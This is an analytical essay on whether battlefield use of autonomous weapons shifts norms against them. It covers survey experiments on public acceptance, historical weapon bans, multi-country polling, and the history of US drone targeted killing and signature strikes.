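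The nuclear taboo grew out of two terrible uses followed by decades of none. Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave the weapon what Tannenwald calls "a special horrifying status", and each later decision not to use it looked more like an obligation. Use strengthened the norm where the horror was unmistakable and most states then stopped. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are developing through many small uses that are hard to tell apart from ordinary strikes, so taboo theory gives less support than its admirers suppose to the idea that use strengthens the norm against delegating life-and-death decisions to AI.

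### Whether people object to the weapon or the damage

If taboos are real, people should object to some weapons even when the damage is the same. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, tested this in January 2023 on 1,046 American adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents imagined Japan in conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, then judged proposed American strikes on a munitions factory.

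The researchers randomly varied the target country, the weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and the death toll ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each respondent saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and picked one from each pair. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each with the others held constant.

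| Change in the proposed strike | Average change in approval, in points |
|---|---|
| Conventional to cyber weapon | +0.06 (not statistically significant) |
| Conventional to cluster munitions | −0.24 |
| Conventional to chemical weapon | −0.73 |
| Conventional to biological weapon | −0.76 |
| Conventional to nuclear weapon | −0.91 |
| "Some" deaths to "many" | −0.33 |
| "Some" deaths to "a massive amount" | −0.57 |
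| 65 to 95 per cent chance of success | +0.18 |

Allison and colleagues call casualties the main influence on approval, and 71 per cent of respondents said casualties were very important. Yet by these estimates, replacing a conventional weapon with a nuclear one lowers approval more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" does. When a nuclear strike had the better chance of success, 76 per cent still chose the other weapon. Fear of retaliation doesn't explain the pattern either, since about 87 per cent expected a significant counterattack after a conventional strike and about 88 per cent after a chemical one.

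This is good evidence that the type of weapon matters to people in its own right. But the six types did not include autonomous weapons. The ranking roughly follows how horrific and indiscriminate people think a weapon is. An autonomous drone can carry the same explosive as a piloted one, so respondents might well have ranked it near conventional weapons unless someone had first persuaded them that the lack of a human decision made it different.

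The results for cluster munitions should also worry campaigners. Most countries have banned them, though the United States has not. Fewer than a third of respondents strongly supported a ban, while more than two-thirds strongly supported banning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A treaty among other countries had evidently not led Americans to feel a comparable revulsion toward cluster munitions.

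### Landmines, blinding lasers and a weapon that is a function

States have banned weapons both after seeing the harm and before it spread. They first restricted landmines in a 1980 CCW protocol, then adopted a stricter version in 1996 that required fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stayed live. Most states decided that this was not enough, and in 1997 they banned anti-personnel mines triggered by their victims. Doctors and victims were central to the campaign because anyone could see the injuries mines caused.

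Blinding lasers, by contrast, were banned before they had come into general use, although Rosert and Sauer mention that some variants had already reached the battlefield. Armed forces in roughly thirty countries had shown interest in military lasers since the mid-1960s, and in 1986 Sweden and Switzerland set out to ban those meant to blind. The ICRC took up the cause in 1989, giving governments expert advice instead of shaming them in public. Most people dread blindness and can easily imagine it. The CCW's parties agreed the ban in 1995.

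How much states gave up by banning blinding lasers is disputed. Mines Action Canada says the lasers had considerable military value, in a memorandum relayed by a post on the blog Duck of Minerva. Others think they had hardly any, in which case the ban would be a poor guide to whether states will give up a weapon that armies badly want.

Autonomous weapons share features with both mines and blinding lasers. Like a mine, an autonomous weapon attacks whatever triggers its sensor, and the ICRC describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. By that description, most states have already banned one machine that kills people without a human decision, the anti-personnel mine. Campaigners most want to stop the use of autonomous weapons against people, which is still uncommon, as the use of blinding lasers was in 1995. A ban could leave other uses alone, just as armies kept their laser range finders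 and anti-vehicle mines.

Autonomous weapons don't cause a distinctive injury that a surgeon could recognise, as mines do, and nobody can tell from a body whether a person approved the strike. Inspection is also harder, because autonomy is a function that software can add to many kinds of weapon. An inspector could count mines, but might not be able to tell by looking at a drone whether it is autonomous. Rosert and Sauer therefore think that states cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category, and propose a legal duty to keep human control instead. The same problem weakens the prediction that visible use will provoke resistance, because people can see a strike without being able to see whether a human approved it, which is why the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya arose.

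### When a line gave way

Submarine warfare is the hardest case for this view to explain. By long custom, a warship had to stop a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this became an easy target. Germany abandoned the rule in 1917, and the outrage helped bring the United States into the war. The naval powers restated the rule in a 1936 protocol, which Germany accepted. Then, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Visible use had provoked condemnation and a written rule, but neither stopped the United States, which had been Germany's most effective critic, from adopting the same practice as soon as it was useful.

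Defenders reply that violations of a norm can still be condemned, much as murder does not repeal the law against it. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal still treated the submarine rules as law, finding that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken them. But it did not base any part of his sentence on those breaches, partly because the British and American navies had fought in a similar way. Chemical weapons support the defenders' argument better. Syria's government denied killing hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in 2013, and within weeks it joined the treaty against chemical weapons under threat of American air strikes.

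The reply holds only if condemnation has consequences for the violator. Syria had to give up its declared chemical weapons, whereas the powers that ignored the submarine protocol faced almost no penalty. Autonomous weapons look more like submarines, because they offer a large military advantage and several powers want them. The mine ban has come under similar pressure. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

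Recent diplomacy gives this view some support. By July 2018, according to Human Rights Watch, more than 100 states had called for a legally binding instrument, compared with 130 now. The increase came during years of heavy publicity about Ukraine and Gaza, but it is modest and also followed years of lobbying. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (Associated Press, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, 2026). Owuamanam thinks someone already crossed that line in Libya, and that the task now is to keep the breach from becoming normal.

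Over the same period, the demands have narrowed. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban on all fully autonomous weapons in 2018. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) asks for rules on meaningful human control and a ban on weapons that target people, and criticizes the draft text under negotiation for not addressing such weapons. On 3 December, after the failed CCW conference, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog urged governments to "revisit" a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

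## The view that acceptance follows results and threat, and what surveys show

People who hold the third view of battlefield precedents think the public and the armed forces accept a way of fighting when it works, when it protects their own side, or when the enemy is already doing it. This would explain the US Navy's turn to unrestricted submarine warfare in 1941. On this view, a precedent does not by itself make a practice more acceptable, and what an army does with autonomous drones in Ukraine matters elsewhere only because it shows others how well the drones perform.

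If repeated use set the standard, acceptance would grow as people got used to a weapon, whether or not they knew how well it worked. If acceptance follows results, it should rise after a success, drop after a failure, and be as easy to lose as to gain. The US Army's treatment of Patriot fits this second pattern, since the Army trusted automatic fire after its apparent success in 1991 and restricted it after the shootdowns of 2003. But the 1991 success was largely imaginary, so acceptance depended on how well people believed the system worked. An armed force that controls the information about its own weapons therefore has considerable influence over whether others accept them.

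The evidence on armed forces is mostly history of this kind, while the evidence on the public comes from surveys and experiments in which people answer questions about weapons that hardly any of them have seen.

### Carpenter, Horowitz and the public conscience

Polls can at least partly test campaigners' appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter used a YouGov survey to ask 1,000 Americans to rate their support for autonomous weapons on a five-point scale and then explain their answers in their own words. About 55 per cent opposed the weapons, and strong opposition was the most common answer. People who were unsure tended to favour caution.

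Supporters mostly wanted the weapons to keep American troops safe, but members of the military and veterans opposed them even more than civilians did. This result, which Carpenter described on the website Good Authority, fits poorly with the view that people accept whatever protects their own side. Few supporters mentioned foreign civilians. Opponents wrote about humanity, conscience and civilian deaths. One opponent wrote, "Killing should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack." Some had practical worries, such as hacking.

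Michael Horowitz, also a political scientist, repeated a version of the question in an experiment published in 2016. Among respondents given no added information, 48 per cent opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported them. Support was higher among those who first read that the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on context, and that it was too early to say that public opposition meant autonomous weapons violated the Martens clause.

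Carpenter objected on the blog Duck of Minerva that people who have to assume a weapon is necessary and effective are no longer consulting their conscience. The comparison was with torture. If a pollster describes a ticking bomb and stipulates that torture would work, more people will approve of it, but this doesn't show that the public has no moral objection to torture. Carpenter also complained that the added information all favoured the weapons. Nobody read that they had malfunctioned or killed civilians. Even so, half the respondents remained opposed after the prompts, according to Carpenter. (This figure sits oddly beside the 48 per cent who were opposed without any prompt, and it may combine several versions of the question.)

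In reply, Horowitz denied having tried to measure the public conscience. He said that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others, and that a version in which they were less effective seemed unnecessary because Carpenter had already shown that people start out opposed. He also criticized unprompted questions. He argued that most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their answers may be first reactions rather than settled opinions. He added that people who dislike all weapons will say they oppose autonomous ones, so their answers don't show what they think of autonomy. Carpenter answered in a comment that the experiment was fine but that it was a mistake to draw a conclusion about the Martens clause from it.

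Carpenter seems right on that narrower point. But Horowitz's results bear more directly on precedents, because they measure how far information can move people's opinions rather than what those opinions are at the start, and a war produces a lot of information about how weapons perform. Experiments present that information as settled fact, whereas during a war people hear conflicting accounts of whom a drone hit and whether a person chose the target. A real success might therefore move opinion less than Horowitz's prompts did.

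### What happens when the machine makes fewer mistakes

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested which information matters. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-mandated operation against the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a training camp in a village, and respondents said whether the commander should use a drone whose remote pilot picks the target or one whose computer program does.

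The researchers randomly divided the respondents into five groups. One was not told how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents, while the others saw figures from supposed earlier operations. The table leaves out the group that also read about accountable officers. The first percentage comes directly from the paper, and the rest are calculated from its odds ratios. The odds are the share who chose the autonomous drone divided by the share who did not, so 7 per cent gives odds of about 0.075. The odds doubled when the risks were equal, then rose tenfold when the piloted drone was slightly more likely to hit civilians.

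| What respondents read about the risk of hitting civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 per cent |
| Equal for both drones | About 13 per cent |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | About 60 per cent |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | About 65 per cent |

A modest difference in accuracy raised support for the autonomous drone from a small minority to a majority. Widening the gap further had no statistically significant effect, and roughly a third of respondents still refused the autonomous drone when it was much safer for civilians. The increase from 7 to 13 per cent is less certain than the rise to a majority, because it disappears when the researchers weight the sample to match the American population.

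The initial aversion seems to come partly from an expectation of error. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents who had seen no figures guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 per cent of the time and the piloted one about 37 per cent. But those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to choose the piloted drone.

The experiment probably overstates how many people would approve of autonomous strikes. The scenario offered two ways of carrying out an attack, and respondents who answered "neither" then had to pick one. A person who thinks the commander should not attack the village may still choose the drone that kills fewer civilians.

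The results also offer little support for two arguments that opponents of autonomous weapons rely on. Respondents who read that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone. A lack of accountability did not seem to explain their reluctance either, since only 8 of the 216 people in the group without figures mentioned it. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but those people were no less likely to choose it.

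The argument from dignity did slightly better. A month after the experiment, 836 of the respondents answered further questions, including whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Those most concerned with dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but this relationship was not statistically significant among people who had read that the piloted drone was riskier. Rosert and Sauer recommended the argument from dignity because better technology cannot refute it. That is logically true, but many people apparently set the objection aside once they believe the machine makes fewer mistakes.

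"Dignity" may be the wrong word for what bothers people. In the survey of 1,037, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between the two deaths, yet 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. Some respondents in the main experiment wrote that killing should be done by human hands. The dignity measure averaged three answers, including one about an imaginary machine for executing prisoners, so it may partly reflect views on punishment.

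Until recently, nearly all such experiments used American respondents, and many featured terrorists, whom people may be especially willing to see killed. In a 2026 study, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, now with Anja Dahlmann, addressed both problems by running the experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China and varying whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The Peace Research Center Prague summarises the results in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Information about the risk of error had similar effects in all four countries. Support was higher in China than elsewhere, and the type of enemy made no significant difference.

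Experiments on four continents support the claim that acceptance follows results, but this study found no support for the claim that acceptance follows threat. However, the study compared two dangerous enemies and did not vary whether the enemy used autonomous weapons. Governments are most likely to argue that they have no choice when the enemy does use them.

The third of respondents who would not change their view may have had a different kind of objection from the many who did. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) sorts opinions into four types, based on whether a person holds the view as a moral conviction and whether it concerns what the weapon inherently is or what happens when someone uses it. A person convinced that no machine may kill a human being should stay opposed however accurate the machine becomes. Someone with an equally strong moral conviction about civilian deaths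 would have a moral reason to support autonomous weapons if they caused fewer. Horowitz and Maxey applied the scheme to two large American surveys and found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had different reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Opposition could therefore fade even where moral conviction is widespread.

### Nine countries in early 2026

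The experiments concern one kind of weapon at a time, while *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examines how people see military AI as a whole. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 internet users for the paper between 28 January and 2 March 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Three of the uses involved lethal force and three did not. Within each set, the system's role grew from analysing information to making suggestions to acting by itself.

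| Use of AI | UK | Germany | US | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.40 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.33 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.36 |
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.38 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.28 |
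| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 5.06 |

The fully autonomous system ranked last in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The paper at one point gives the midpoint as 3.5 instead and reports that every rating exceeded it. Finland's average was 4.22, France's 4.42, Italy's 4.65 and Spain's 4.87. China had the highest average across all six uses, at 5.39. Small gaps between countries mean little, because people in different countries may use such scales differently.

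Respondents probably rated the autonomous system higher than they would have rated the kind of weapon that campaigners have in mind. The question described an AI-controlled "defence system", which may have made people think of something like Iron Dome. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that moral objections would have counted for more if the question had been about an offensive weapon. In France, 326 of the 1,000 respondents gave the autonomous system no rating, as did 233 in the United Kingdom, so Horowitz's suspicion that many people have no opinion on the subject still looks reasonable ten years later.

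Respondents had weaker reservations about software that proposes targets. In Taiwan they rated it almost exactly as highly as software that studies satellite images, and in the other three countries in the table they rated it less than half a point lower. People seem fairly comfortable as long as a human stays involved. The survey did not cover how much that human would have to know or how much time they would have to decide. If human approval became a formality, the public would have accepted something close to the use of AI it likes least.

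Jungherr and colleagues then tested which general attitudes went with support for military AI, measured as the average of the six ratings. Support might depend on people's opinions of AI, of machines that kill, or of military force. Opinions of AI had by far the strongest association with support. The researchers measured these on a seven-point scale, asking, for example, whether AI would help the economy grow and help governments manage crises. Each extra point went with 0.45 points more support for military AI, once the other attitudes, age, gender and education were held constant. Someone who scored 6 on the benefits of AI would be about 1.8 points more supportive than a similar person who scored 2.

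A hawkish outlook came second, with each point on the scale associated with 0.17 points more support. Principled opposition to machines that kill had almost no relationship to the overall average (−0.01). In a further analysis of the fully autonomous system alone, this opposition was associated with lower support, but the perceived benefits of AI were still about four times as strongly related to the rating.

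That result is surprising because people agreed overwhelmingly with the principle. Average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.13 out of 7 in Britain, 6.05 in the United States and 5.71 in Taiwan. Yet the Taiwanese also gave an average of 5.06 to a system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Some may have assumed that whoever switches on a defence system controls it. But people also find it easy to agree with a principle when agreeing requires nothing of them, so campaigners should be careful about treating such answers as a promise to oppose a particular weapon.

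Two of the results went against the researchers' expectations. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, by 0.10 points for each point on the scale, and so were people with more confidence in the international order. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may want their own country to have it before an enemy does, or may simply regard AI as important, for good and ill. Another possibility is that some respondents tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which would create correlations between unrelated scales. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

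The first explanation would support the view that threat drives acceptance, and the survey provides some other evidence for it. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. But the relationship is small. In Finland, a person with no trust in Russia would be only about 0.3 points more supportive than one with complete trust. Jungherr and colleagues also cite work by DiGiuseppe and others that links support for autonomous weapons to competition with adversaries and to those adversaries' actions. On present evidence, threat probably matters, but less clearly than performance does.

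Opinions of military AI are linked to opinions of AI in general, which complicates the expectation that battlefield use will change civilian attitudes. Most people encounter AI in a chatbot long before they read about it in a weapon, so their experience of civilian AI may well shape their views of military AI. That influence could also lower support. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that more Americans expected AI to do harm than good in their daily lives. If opinion of military AI follows opinion of AI in general, problems with chatbots could make people less willing to accept autonomous drones, even if nothing changed on the battlefield.

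### Whether opinion has moved

To see whether a war has changed opinion, researchers need answers to the same question from before and after it. The best available series comes from Ipsos, which asked about the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets "without human intervention". Ipsos told respondents that these weapons differed from current drones, whose targets were chosen by humans. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019) reported the first two rounds, and Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) added a third.

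| When Ipsos asked | Countries | Oppose | Support | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 24 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| November to December 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 28 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

Opposition rose by five points and then did not change. Changes in the list of countries can explain only a little of the rise. Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands joined in 2018, but their average opposition was also 61 per cent. Saudi Arabia dropped out, but one country among 24 could have shifted the average by no more than about two points. The third round included people up to the age of 74, the second only up to 64, and older people are more opposed, so opposition among people of the same age may have fallen slightly between 2018 and 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) presents the final round as evidence that opposition "remains strong",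 which is fair, though the organisation commissioned the poll for its own campaign.

The reasons people gave were just as steady. In both later rounds, 66 per cent of opponents said that the weapons crossed a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. The drone experiment suggests that good results could still change some of these opponents' minds. Ticking a statement on a list shows that people agree with it, but not that they would hold to it if the machine turned out to be more accurate.

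Individual countries moved more than the average. In India, support fell from 60 per cent to 50, then rose to 56. In China, support fell from 47 to 32 per cent between the first two rounds. Human Rights Watch then reported that Chinese opposition had fallen from 60 to 53 per cent in the third. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* put American support at 34 per cent in January 2017, and by late 2018 it was 24. American opposition has been close to half in every poll, at 55 per cent in Carpenter's, 48 in Horowitz's baseline, and 52 and 55 in the last two Ipsos rounds. The wording varied too much for a strict comparison, but there is no sign of a large shift in either direction between 2013 and 2020.

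Israel is the most interesting case because it was already among the countries most active in developing such weapons. In 2018, 41 per cent of Israelis were in favour of them and 41 per cent were against. Two years later, 53 per cent were against. That twelve-point increase is larger than the difference of about seven points that chance alone could produce, given that Ipsos surveyed 500 people each time. Living in a country that builds autonomous weapons had evidently not made Israelis steadily more accepting of them. However, the respondents were more urban, educated or affluent than the Israeli population as a whole, and both polls came before the war in Gaza.

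The series ended in January 2021, a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before most people had heard of any army using AI to choose targets. It therefore cannot show whether the fighting in Ukraine, Gaza or Iran changed anyone's mind.

Later polls don't fill the gap. Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) announced a survey of 20,025 adults, including 500 Israelis, in the autumn of 2024. The survey was well timed, but it covered the development of the weapons as well as their use, and the announcement gives the method without the results. Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019) describes an older YouGov poll that asked people in ten European countries whether their government should work towards an international ban. Large majorities of men and women said yes. In Finland 60 per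 cent did, and 28 per cent did not know. But support for a ban doesn't measure acceptance of use, because a person can oppose the use of a weapon and still think a treaty is pointless, or favour a treaty and want the weapon until everyone signs.

The 2026 survey and the Ipsos series are too different to show that opinion has softened. Most Americans opposed autonomous weapons in 2020, and their average rating was slightly favourable in 2026, but the two surveys asked different questions. Ipsos asked about support for a weapon "in war", while the 2026 survey asked how appropriate a defence system was. The Ipsos figure is also a share of people opposed, whereas the 2026 figure is an average on a scale, which could be 4.31 even if a large minority gave the lowest rating.

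The polls also do not establish a trend among the people closest to these weapons. None of them included Ukrainians. Russians took part in all three Ipsos rounds, and their opposition fell from 69 per cent to 59 and then 58, but these rounds also took place before the full-scale invasion. Stop Killer Robots (2026) wrote in August that "public alarm is growing". That may be right, but no repeated poll supports either that claim or the opposite one, that people have got used to machines choosing targets.

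Few studies of attitudes to AI test what causes those attitudes, which is where research would help most. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies, of which 28 per cent concerned the United States and only 12 per cent were survey experiments. Most of the rest were single surveys or used other methods that do not test causes.

### Why one survey cannot show the effect of a war

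The survey can't show whether Finns' acceptance of the autonomous defence system rose, fell or stayed the same between 2021 and 2026, because nobody asked them in 2021. Their average rating in 2026 was 4.22. If the 2021 average had been 3.7, that would be a rise of about half a point, and the war in Ukraine would be an obvious explanation. An earlier average of 4.7 would make the 2026 rating look like a backlash.

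An earlier figure would not be enough to isolate the war's effect, because between 2021 and 2026 Finland also joined NATO and chatbots became part of everyday life, and either could have changed what Finns think of military AI. A better design would also follow a second country with similar exposure to chatbots but less exposure to the war. If support rose by 0.5 points in Finland and 0.3 in the other country, the war's effect would be roughly 0.2 points, provided that opinion in the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel. Such a country is hard to find, because the invasion alarmed most of Europe and people everywhere have seen videos of drone attacks.

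Even then, 0.2 points would be the effect of the war as a whole. Fear of Russia could make Finns more favourable to tanks and artillery too, even if they had learned nothing from the use of autonomous weapons. To isolate the effect of the precedent, pollsters would have to ask about ordinary weapons at the same time and see whether support for autonomous ones rose more.

Comparing countries at a single moment doesn't solve the problem. Finland and Taiwan both have a powerful and threatening neighbour, but Finland's rating for the autonomous system is close to Germany's, while Taiwan's is 0.84 points higher than Finland's. Only about 5 per cent of the variation in overall support in the 2026 survey is between countries, and the rest is between people in the same country, who have watched the same wars.

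The survey may still become useful as a baseline. Ipsos finished the interviews on 2 March 2026, two days before the Washington Post reported that an AI model was central to the American campaign against Iran. If researchers asked the same nine populations the same six questions again, they could at least establish whether opinion had changed, and whether it had changed more for the system that kills without human intervention than for the other five uses.

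## Whether armed drones loosened the rules on killing

Armed drones have a longer record than AI-guided weapons that pick their own targets. The United States has used drones to kill people since 2001. American officials had publicly condemned the killing of named enemies just months before the first strikes. Drones are therefore a good case for studying how a new weapon affects an existing norm.

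### What a drone crew decides

People still selected targets and approved strikes with the Predator and its successor, the Reaper, but they did so in different circumstances.

Because a drone's crew is out of danger, a government can strike in places where it would not risk sending soldiers. Drones can also circle for hours, so the people watching can learn who visits a house and when. Together with intercepted phone data, this surveillance produced more material than analysts could look through, so they gave part of the work of finding and identifying targets to software that traced people's movements and contacts.

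### From criticising Israel to following it

In 1976, after a Senate inquiry into CIA plots against foreign leaders, President Ford banned assassination by executive order. The order didn't define assassination, but *Killing Norms Softly* (Banka and Quinn, 2018) shows that officials took the ban seriously for the next 25 years. In the 1980s the Reagan administration planned to pay Lebanese teams to kill militants who had bombed American buildings. It dropped the plan after a prospective contractor set off an unapproved car bomb that killed eighty people. When President Clinton authorised an operation against Osama bin Laden in 1998, the CIA understood that it had to try to capture him. One senior officer later said they would have refused a direct order to kill him.

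By July 2001, Israel was killing people it considered senior terrorists in Gaza and the West Bank with small arms, piloted aircraft and drones, according to The Intercept (2018). The American ambassador, Martin Indyk, objected that month: "They are extrajudicial killings, and we do not support that."

Within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush secretly gave the CIA broad permission to kill members of al-Qaeda. The first such strike away from a conventional battlefield came on 3 November 2002, when a drone killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi and five others in Yemen. The deputy defence secretary praised the strike on CNN, which annoyed Yemen's government because it had agreed to claim the strike as its own. For almost a decade afterwards, no senior American official spoke on the record about a targeted killing.

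Drones did not cause this reversal, since the permission came before the first armed drone mission. Banka and Quinn think the United States would probably have carried out targeted killings without them. But earlier presidents had held back partly because such operations were risky and likely to fail. In 1999 an unarmed drone spotted bin Laden in Afghanistan, and he escaped during the five hours the Pentagon needed to prepare a missile strike. Arming the drone removed that delay. Drones therefore help to explain why the exception became so large once the attacks of 2001 had weakened the norm. By one count, the Bush administration authorised nine strikes outside conventional combat in its first seven years and 36 in its last.

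Banka and Quinn argue that the practice became normal through "quasi-secrecy". Officials refused to confirm the strikes while leaks kept the public informed, so people got used to the killings before the government had to defend them. This partial secrecy may have helped weaken the norm, although hiding a breach is usually a sign that a norm still has force. The paper takes American acceptance as its premise, so it is stronger on how that acceptance came about than on whether it did.

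The Obama administration eventually defended the strikes as legal, arguing that they were part of an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces. Siemion (2017) explains in *Presidential Policy Guidance* that legal experts and allied governments thought the stricter rules of law enforcement applied outside recognised war zones. The administration also wrote of a "continuing, imminent threat", although "imminent" ordinarily describes an attack that is about to happen. Bode and Huelss argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (E-International Relations) that such interpretations left the law unclear and made force easier to justify.

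Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli army's international law department, has said, "International law progresses through violations." Britain's conduct gives him some support. In April 2004 its representative told the UN Security Council that Israel's killings were "unlawful", according to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs. In 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, and the prime minister defended the strike as self-defence. Britain could argue that the cases differ because no police force could reach Khan, whereas Israel was acting in territory it occupied. When Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in 2024, most governments other than Hezbollah's allies did not condemn the assassination itself. Asia Times took this as a sign that Western governments had grown comfortable with targeted killing, though they may simply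 have had little sympathy for Nasrallah.

### Limits that each president rewrote

Obama's officials worried about the precedent they were setting for later presidents and for other countries acquiring drones. In May 2013 Obama signed policy limits on strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", so they did not cover Afghanistan, Iraq or Syria. Before a strike, officials had to judge that capture was not feasible, though exceptions were possible in extraordinary cases.

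In 2017, Trump replaced these limits with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*. Biden tightened the limits again in October 2022, when he signed the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*.

| | Obama, 2013 | Trump, 2017 | Biden, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the threat | The individual | The individual's group | The individual |
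| Who approves | The agency's head if senior officials all agree, otherwise the president | The president for a new group and in some other cases, otherwise officials | The president, person by person |
| Targets other than identified individuals | Need a separate justification | Proposals need not treat them separately | Need an exception, which the president can grant in advance |
| Harm to civilians | Near certainty of none | Near certainty of none | Near certainty of none |

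All three presidents kept the same standard for civilians but differed mainly on whom the United States could target. Under the 2017 change, the most important one here, officials no longer have to show that a particular member of a threatening group is dangerous, only that the person belongs to it.

These limits were policy, so a new president could cancel them with a signature. Trump did so on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then gave commanders more freedom to order strikes and let them target a wider range of people.

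Since September 2025 the United States has also attacked boats that it says carry drugs. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reported 73 disclosed attacks and at least 246 deaths by 30 November. The military called the latest six dead "narco-terrorists" but did not name them. The White House describes the attacks as self-defence against organisations it has designated as terrorist. This closely resembles the earlier argument about al-Qaeda, though the administration relies on the president's constitutional powers instead of the law Congress passed in 2001. The announcement of the latest attack did not mention a drone. The looser standard may have begun with counterterrorism and drones, but it no longer depends on them.

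### Killing by pattern

Enemark, in *Drone Violence as Wild Justice*, distinguishes personality strikes, which target named individuals, from signature strikes, which target unidentified people whose behaviour matches characteristics, or "signatures", that the attackers associate with terrorism. Heller (2013), in *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, wrote that signature strikes made up the vast majority of American drone attacks.

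Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) repeats a Reuters figure that often accompanies this claim: of about 500 "militants" whom drones killed between 2008 and 2010, only 8 per cent were mid-level or higher. But the figure measures rank, and the CIA might have known a junior fighter's name, so it cannot show how many of the dead were unidentified.

Signature strikes often begin with long surveillance. Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012) describes how analysts build a "pattern of life" by combining continuous video with algorithms that trace people's movements and networks. If the pattern looks suspicious enough, an official can approve a strike.

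An attack can be lawful even when the attacker doesn't know the target's name. Soldiers in ordinary wars rarely know whom they are shooting at, and identify targets by their uniforms or conduct. Heller examined fourteen signatures and found some legally adequate, including transporting weapons and being in a known al-Qaeda compound, according to testimony published by CNAS (2013), a Washington think tank. "Facilitating terrorist activity" was adequate only on some readings, since it could cover both supplying ammunition during a battle and much less direct help. Heller worried more about evidence. In a talk summarised by the UCLA International Institute, he said that documented killings of civilians pointed to strikes without sufficient evidence of a signature.

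A signature can seem accurate and still match mostly innocent people. Suppose 200 fighters live in a district of 50,000 people, and a signature matches 90 per cent of the fighters but only 1 per cent of everyone else. It will match 180 fighters and 498 other people, so nearly three-quarters of its matches will be innocent. Fighters are so rare that even a small error rate among everyone else produces most of the matches. Analysts can reduce the problem by watching each person for longer and looking for other explanations, such as a doctor who visits many houses. If they stop doing this, the number of wrong targets could rise sharply.

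Critics see signature strikes as a forerunner of autonomous targeting because both can rest on a description of a type of person. Once officials define a target by features that sensors can detect, a machine could in principle apply the definition. Bode and Huelss point to SKYNET, an American programme that used machine learning to look for suspicious patterns in metadata (records about communications rather than their content). They also quote Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency: "We kill people based on metadata."

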